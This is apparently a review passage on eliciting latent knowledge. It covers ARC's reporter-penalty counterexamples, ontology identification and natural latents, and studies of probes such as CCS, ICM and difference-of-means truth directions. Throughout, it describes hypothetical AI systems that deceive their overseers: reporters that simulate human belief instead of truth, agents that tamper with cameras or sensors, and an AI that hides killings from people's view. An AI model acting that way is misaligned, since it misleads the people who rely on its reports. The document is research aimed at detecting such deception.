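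**Reading few activations.** Several entrants wanted to limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, a version of the robber case applies, because it may take fewer activations to tell what the human will believe than to tell what is true. If the reporter must always read the same few activations, an honest one may be unable to answer, since a predictor that keeps a list of facts might store each fact in a different place every time. A third version gives many reporters random parts of the predictor, in the hope that some parts allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs so much less information than translation that nearly every part sufficient for translation also allows simulation.

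**Compression.** Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as "P", suggested condensing the predictor's state into a summary that contains enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. But the shortest such summary might be a code for what a human would believe. This code could omit everything in the predictor that means nothing to people, and it would reproduce people's mistakes. The naive way to compute it involves listing every possible world, so the Alignment Research Center is unsure whether this counterexample is feasible and thinks compression does make a bad reporter's job harder.

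**Causal counterfactuals.** Abram Demski's proposal makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "gone", recomputes everything that depends on the change, and asks the reporter further questions. A person then judges whether the new answers make sense together. A bad reporter could pass by treating one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human who watches the footage. If the signal has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who answers on that assumption. Altering the signal is a very small change, so the procedure picks it, and the answers look sensible.

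Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising the difference between one reporter and the next. Translating what the first predictor represents may be the easiest method for its reporter to learn, and each later reporter would then need only a small update. This resembles the common hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. But a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking drifting objects and later begin to track single cells as well. Even if the new method hardly affects the forecasts at first, the reporter would have to learn an entirely new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about only some of what the predictor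 represents.

### Does a conceivable failure count?

Most of these counterexamples assume that honest translation takes much more complexity or computation than simulating a human. They show that a penalty can fail in that case, but not that it will fail on a real network. The Alignment Research Center claimed only that the sensor and experiment proposals could fail, and did not estimate how likely this was. If a network recorded the diamond's presence in a single activation, even a basic preference for simple reporters might be enough to produce one that reads that activation, although someone would still have to rule out that the activation tracks what people believe instead.

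One could therefore reasonably object that the worst-case standard is too strict. Engineers don't reject a bridge because some conceivable load would bring it down. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method could suddenly stop working as models improve, leaving too little time to invent another. They add that the worst case might be easier to work on, because researchers can use very simplified examples and a demanding goal leaves fewer strategies to consider. Researchers can also study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. If every strategy fails, they will at least have a better idea of what to watch for in real systems. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* adds that a failed search would probably identify simple situations in which severe misalignment seems unavoidable.

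This is a good reason to do such research but a weaker reason to discard a method that fails only in theory, and Christiano and colleagues don't suggest discarding one. If they had to protect people from a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of these penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter mentioned tampering. When reporters that agreed in training later disagree, the reassuring ones are more likely to be simulating a human, so one honest reporter could be enough. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. Christiano and colleagues also expected the approach to fail on large models that do their own learning or planning inside the network.

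In December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance of finding a solution that works in the worst case and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the picture substantially. His two co-authors had different views. These odds are now mainly of historical interest because the Alignment Research Center has since turned to explaining a network's behaviour from its weights.

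## Matching a model's concepts to human concepts

To answer honestly, a reporter needs a translation from the predictor's concepts into human ones. Researchers call the search for this translation ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues use the term for simplified cases, such as the two Bayes nets, where the only difficulty is working out how the model's variables correspond to a person's. An earlier version of the problem concerned an agent's goals rather than its answers.

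### Carrying a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to one model of the world and which then learns a better model. Suppose programmers want the agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, leaving the utility function with nothing to apply to. This problem is called an ontological crisis. Defining utility over the agent's sensor readings would avoid it, since the readings stay the same whatever the model, but the agent might then tamper with the thermometer instead of controlling the room's temperature, which is what the programmers care about.

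The proposed solution uses a function φ to translate states of the new model, O₁, into states of the old model, O₀. For each state of O₁, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state of O₀. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The choice of φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to pairing their states one to one.

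The method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the chance of each observation in each state. A second function, φ⁻¹, translates from the old model to the new one, although it need not exactly reverse φ. With a good pair of functions, either model can simulate the other. We can take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, apply action x there and translate the result back, and this should match the new model's own prediction. The best pair minimises

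Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first.

In one example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points gave this translation as the best of ten runs:

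| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But this case is easy because the agent can see the ends. If its goal had been old square 3, the same translation would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That is correct if the programmers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left", and neither model contains the information needed to tell which they meant. The method also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. It was a first attempt, and de Blanc called it ad hoc.

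### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a harder case, in which someone with unlimited computing power wants to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond can be defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmer faces two difficulties. Perhaps nobody knows what carbon atoms are ultimately made of (unknown substrate), and even someone who did know might be unable to find them in the program's model (unknown representation).

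Unknown representation is a problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its sensory input. One of those programs might contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for identifying what represents a diamond in an arbitrary program. The programmer understands only the program's output, such as a predicted camera image. If AIXI's goal were to see pictures of diamonds, it would take over its own camera and show itself those pictures.

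The programmer could restrict the agent's hypotheses to programs that simulate classical atoms, each with a label for its element and a list of its neighbours. Counting diamonds would then be trivial, but the real universe obeys quantum physics. When the agent discovers this through experiments, the simplest explanation still allowed is a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer and would not care about diamonds in ours.

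A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital has no formula for this step, and it can involve value judgments. For example, the agent would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon. People must similarly decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. The agent would probably face such decisions long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

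Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models with explicit causes, so that it could identify diamonds either as whatever causes pictures of diamonds or by a structural description. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but "programmer" is another concept it would have to find in its new model.

A commenter on the page objects that the example is misleading because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, which nobody would attempt for most human concepts. The commenter argues that an agent that learned a concept from experience could use the same learning process to update it when its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but it does not solve the vault problem, because learning from labelled scenes can also produce a human simulator.

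### From unfamiliar physics to messy mismatches

Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch as deep as one over basic physics, such as solid objects versus atoms, is unlikely, though it makes a simple example. A model might also use higher-level concepts than people do. For instance, it might forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Someone could in principle derive facts about individuals from those principles, but a long derivation would again favour the human simulator.

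They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's computation doesn't divide into levels or even into anything a person would recognise as a concept. Researchers who look inside a large language model recognise some structures but fail to recognise many others. The unrecognised structures could be human concepts nobody has identified yet, or part of the model's computation could have no short explanation. Models might also become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

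*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) evaluates methods that break activations into simpler features, using concepts the researchers already know. It reports that most features respond to only one concept, but that each concept is spread across many features. Changing one feature often affects several concepts, even in idealised settings. A dictionary that pairs each feature with one word would therefore omit many of these relationships.

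John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, approaches the problem from the human side in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer rather than observe, which Wentworth calls latent variables. For example, someone can care about the happiness of people they will never meet. Suppose an AI shows this person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep killings out of the news.

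The AI should therefore serve what the person values, not the person's impression of it. But the person's values depend on variables in the person's own model, and some of these, such as the happiness of ghosts, may match nothing real. If the AI adopts the person's model, it may make wrong predictions, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in the AI's own model. The pointers problem is to define what it means for a person's latent variables to correspond to something in the world or in another model, and then to find what they correspond to. Without such a definition, there is no way to say what would make a reporter's translation correct.

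### Natural latents

Wentworth is nevertheless optimistic that many human concepts have counterparts in an AI's model. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. An alien that examined one tree could learn something about other trees, so it would have a reason to group them together whatever else it believed. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's model is likely to contain something that matches "tree" and perhaps "diamond".

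Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a match must exist. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions about these but may use different latent variables to explain them. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
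- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it accurately from either region. Once we know it, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

The theorem states that if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable fully determines Alice's. Once we know the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we compute from X₁ is independent of anything we compute from X₂. But redundancy means we can compute Alice's variable from either one and always get the same value. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so knowing Bob's variable must fix Alice's.

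The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, because each satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Therefore, only natural latents give Alice this guarantee whatever Bob uses.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Both batches usually have the same majority side, unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely at first, someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

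The guarantee depends on assumptions that limit how far it helps with a reporter. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observables, but in the vault example the owner gives the diamond a 95% chance of appearing on camera, while the predictor is certain that it will. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. If X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the footage and the tampering is perfect, neither part reveals where the diamond is, so its location fails the redundancy condition.

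Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem does not provide the translation or limit how much computation it takes. Since Bob's variable can be the raw data, the guarantee holds even for a network that has stored its input and inferred nothing from it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay on this research, says the research has too few worked examples and that these are often only loosely connected to the mathematics.

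Wentworth and Lorell also argue informally that real systems will tend to use natural latents. Any variable that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information as a natural latent, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using the natural one. A system with missing or unreliable inputs would benefit from tracking what it can infer from several of them. Whether trained networks use natural latents is an empirical question.

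### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks train on images and others on text. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each model, then measured how much the vision model's list overlapped with the language model's. The overlap was larger for better language models.

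Some of the apparent convergence in such studies comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise when networks have more activations per layer or more layers to compare, even if the networks have nothing in common. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected each score by comparing it with scores for randomly matched images and captions. The correction reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

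*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. After they corrected for chance, this number also generally rose with the models' capacity. The trend weakened as they required the links' lengths to match more closely.

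A larger test gives more reason for doubt. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of items that could count as neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. The average overlap between a vision model's list of ten neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. Both kinds of model may match a car with the only other car in a small collection, but among millions of items a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

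The overlap stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, always covering 1% of its items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues think the earlier studies mostly measured agreement about broad categories. They also tested 55 language models, and the recent ones no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured with reasoning benchmarks. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% as high as agreement between vision models.

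These results are compatible if we specify what the models share, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also does. Networks agree well on broad categories and less well on finer distinctions. This is more encouraging for finding "car" in a network than for the vault, where the reporter has to distinguish a diamond from a good fake. Networks could also agree with each other and still differ from people, or agree because they learned from the same human writing and photographs.

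*Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a classifier that had to sort a language model's activations into groups, which were not specified in advance, before answering a yes-or-no question. Some of the groups matched familiar human categories, such as whether a name referred to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, did not match the standard labels.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

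If people lack a concept that a model uses, they may be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the line of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the corresponding concept from example positions and the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

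Four top grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the concepts, and solved new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, practice or luck could explain part of the improvement, but the study is evidence that humans can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without needing names for them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* proposes inventing new words for machine concepts, on the grounds that existing human languages are not adequate for describing them. Chess suits either approach unusually well because players can test a new idea by playing it out, whereas the owner of the vault has no such test for whether the diamond is there.

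### Will training find the right translation anyway?

Ordinary training may produce a direct translator by default, which would make all of this work unnecessary. Theorists can prove that no learning method beats any other on average across all conceivable problems, yet learning works well in practice because the real world is full of regularities. The breaker's counterexamples might likewise be irrelevant to real networks.

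Sceptics reply that good generalization elsewhere is not evidence for this, because a human simulator would also generalize well. It would correctly predict what people would say about new scenes. We know that image classifiers generalize well because we can check their answers on new images, but we have little comparable evidence about reporters in situations that would fool their evaluators. Better evidence would come from cases in which a network has the relevant information, people without it would give the wrong answer, and the researchers know the truth.

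## Finding truth in activations without labels

A human simulator does well in training because people supply the labels, and without labels it has no human answers to copy. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made the first practical attempt to find truth in activations without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a language model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, as truth must. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to look beyond outputs, proving that feedback on an agent's behaviour alone, even if perfect, can't guarantee an honest agent.

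### Paired statements and a two-part loss

CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes out each one with both answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". One of these is true, and the method doesn't need a label for which one. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations at the last word.

The two recordings differ most obviously in their last word, so a probe could separate them by detecting "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the activations by subtracting the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, then doing the same for the "No" versions. If an activation averages 5 over the "Yes" versions and 1 over the "No" versions, both averages become 0.

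From the normalized activations, a linear probe then computes p, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. The loss for one question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It is also zero for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the confidence term, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Training minimises the average loss over all questions.

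To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and treats an average above 0.5 as "yes". But a probe that classified every true statement as false and every false one as true would also have zero loss. Burns and colleagues therefore measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the higher figure, so no probe could score below 50%. This step uses labels, although Burns and colleagues describe a way to avoid using them in principle.

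### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all now long superseded, on ten datasets that included film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS failed to recover much of the available information.

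"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports an attempt to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is some evidence that UnifiedQA still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, but it is weaker than it looks, because most of the models were not misled and correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar prompt may have confused UnifiedQA. None of the experiments involved a model that was actively lying.

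Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction along which data vary most, did almost as well. It reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between paired activations, without requiring logical consistency. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. The result also suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little.

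### A feature that fits as well as truth

A probe could respond to whether a question contains a number. If the question contains one, the probe would give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0. If it doesn't, the probe would reverse these probabilities.

| Statement | Actually true? | Truth probe | Number probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
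| Are cats mammals? No | no | 0 | 1 |
| Is 7 + 5 = 12? Yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is 7 + 5 = 12? No | no | 0 | 0 |

For the question about cats, the number probe's loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. For the sum, it is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. The truth probe also has zero loss on both. Yet the number probe gets only one of the two questions right, and reversing its answers would still leave one right and one wrong.

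Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the same construction works for every yes-or-no feature of a question. They also prove that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss. The conversion replaces both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. This second proof uses a corrected loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth.

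The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear one exists. The two statements in a pair either both contain a number or both lack one, so a direction that encoded only this would give them the same probability. The number probe needs a direction that combines the presence of a number with the final "Yes" or "No", and a real network may not have one.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

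Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, positive and negative film reviews and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA and a standard clustering method separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values gave different results, and many separated the two words perfectly. PCA used only the differences between paired activations, so the network must have combined the inserted word with the answer in the way the number probe requires.

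Real data rarely contain anything so artificial, so the researchers next inserted a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion from Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert on film reviews. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

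In a third version, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic but never gave her opinion of the text in question. She classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

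The results also depended on ordinary choices of prompt wording. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes did better when the prompt said to interpret each question literally. A researcher without labels would have had no principled way to choose between the prompts.

### Sentences with "not" in them

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that CCS could fail even without an added distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann tested Meta's LLaMA 30b on pairs of short factual sentences, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation. At one of these layers, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and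 0.01 to sentences with one, although only about half of each group were true. Normalization was supposed to remove this difference. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better version of CCS might succeed.

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. After training on statements with few negations, they classified about 82% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of the negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53–60%.

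Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against interpreting a CCS probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If the model's confidence in a statement were 60%, a probe that output 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Whose beliefs are consistent?

A better consistency test would rule out some of these features, including easy cases like bananas, but many properties close to truth are just as consistent as truth itself. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" always add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that even a check against all the axioms of probability could not distinguish truth from every such property.

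Farquhar and colleagues worry most that CCS could find the beliefs of a simulated person instead of the model's. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a model predict internet text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. In the vault example, someone who watches the footage and is 99.9% sure the diamond is there is 0.1% sure it isn't. CCS could find this person's view, which is the human simulator's answer, without using any human labels.

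Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent a great many features, and that other people's beliefs are useful enough to be among them. But their experiments don't establish that the probes found Alice's beliefs. As they acknowledge, a probe might only have detected whether the word in her stated opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. CCS has been shown to fail to single out truth, but the argument about simulated beliefs remains a plausible prediction about capable models.

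In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help with aligning AI, and a 70% chance that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

### Repairing the probe

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what each term of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence term reached average accuracies of 81–100%. Probes trained with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, reached 60–70%. They did worse because a probe can be consistent by choosing a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so that every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with more variation, which in these datasets often include truth.

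Schouten and Bloem instead require consistency relative to variation. Along the right direction, the sum of the two activations in a pair should vary little compared with the activations themselves. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values. The method is about as accurate as CCS. It can also show that a dataset contrasts several features at once, which seems to explain why CCS does badly on some datasets, but it still doesn't identify which feature is truth.

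*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) adapts CCS to measure whether a model's representations of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the statements are inverted. This tests coherence, so it doesn't solve the problem of identifying truth either.

### Letting the model label its own data

The main replacement for CCS no longer uses a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a language model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

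α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without that penalty, the search might give every example the same label, which is very predictable.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

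| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were the benchmarks' reference answers in the first two tasks and individual human judgments in the third. Part of the advantage over CCS probably comes from retraining the whole model instead of fitting a linear probe, but the results are close to those of ordinary supervised training. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

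Mutual prediction is a stronger requirement than negation consistency, since random answers would fail it. But it doesn't single out truth, because the opinions of one political group also predict one another. ICM finds a concept that is prominent in the model, and it fails when the desired concept isn't prominent. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. ICM also relies on the model's output probabilities, so it offers less protection than a probe might against a model that has learned to give false answers.

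Much of ICM's success may not depend on its elaborate search. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared ICM with simpler methods. One of these, bootstrapping, repeatedly puts the model's own answers into the next prompt as examples. It produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because coherent labels are the simplest to describe given what the model learned from its original training data. This would favour truth where the data make truth the simplest pattern, but a widespread error could be simple too.

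Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can also make it worse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on the majority vote among its answers improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly as it reinforced its mistakes. Hiding the wrong labels kept performance stable, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

### Harder tests in 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work. It tests CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, along with probes trained on easy labelled questions, under conditions closer to those where people would need them.

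Prominent distractions remained a serious problem. When a prompt about a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Given statements by politicians, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Only methods that combined many PCA directions avoided this.

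The methods also performed poorly when the training data was unbalanced, as it would be for a company that wants to detect malicious computer commands but mostly has examples of harmless ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about maths.

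Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised probes and adding labels for easy questions. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They did not test methods that retrain the model, so the results don't directly measure ICM. They also did not study models that deliberately interfere with the search. Still, no method they tested could be trusted under all these conditions. If such a method were used to detect lawbreaking that people can't recognise, nobody would have the labels needed to notice that it had found the wrong feature.

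A few reliable labels could rule out many wrong features if the labelled examples include cases where those features differ from truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that even perfect labels can't distinguish the true answer from the answer a task calls for if the two are the same in every training example.

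## Probes trained on labelled truths and lies

Simple facts are easy to label reliably. Anyone can check that Tokyo is in Japan or that 61 is less than 74, so a researcher can record a language model's activations on many true and false statements and look for a feature that separates the two groups. It is harder to show that this feature still tracks the truth when the model's output does not.

### Subtracting two averages

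Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on short, uncontroversial statements and recorded the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each one. Write μ⁺ for the average activations over the true statements and μ⁻ for the average over the false ones. The difference-of-means direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the simplest probe based on it computes p = sigmoid(θ·h) for a new list of activations h.

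Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can miss this direction. Suppose a model has only two activations. A true statement adds 1 to the first activation, and a false one subtracts 1 from it. Statements about Europe also add 1 to both activations, and all others subtract 1 from both. True statements then have the activations (2, 1) or (0, −1), and false ones have (0, 1) or (−2, −1). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which is the direction in which this model represents truth. Logistic regression would instead find the direction (1, −1), because it gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. The direction (1, −1) separates the examples perfectly, but only by using the second activation to cancel the effect of Europe.

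The plain difference of means has the opposite weakness. In the example, it gives a true statement at (0, −1) and a false one at (0, 1) the same score, 0. Marks and Tegmark therefore also use a corrected probe, p = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ measures how the activations vary together among statements with the same truth value. The correction tilts the probe towards (1, −1). They use the corrected probe only on new statements of the same kind as the training data, since other features may vary differently in other kinds of statements.

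A direction found in this way might track how likely a statement is as text instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, where likely text is often false. For example, LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and the model's log probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated statements about cities, compared with 0.85 for the plain versions.

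The representation of truth also changed with model size. In the 13-billion-weight model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. In the 70-billion-weight model, both separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something less abstract, such as how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so close association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. This would help to explain the trouble with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found. It is also a reason to train on both plain and negated statements, so that a probe can't rely on association.

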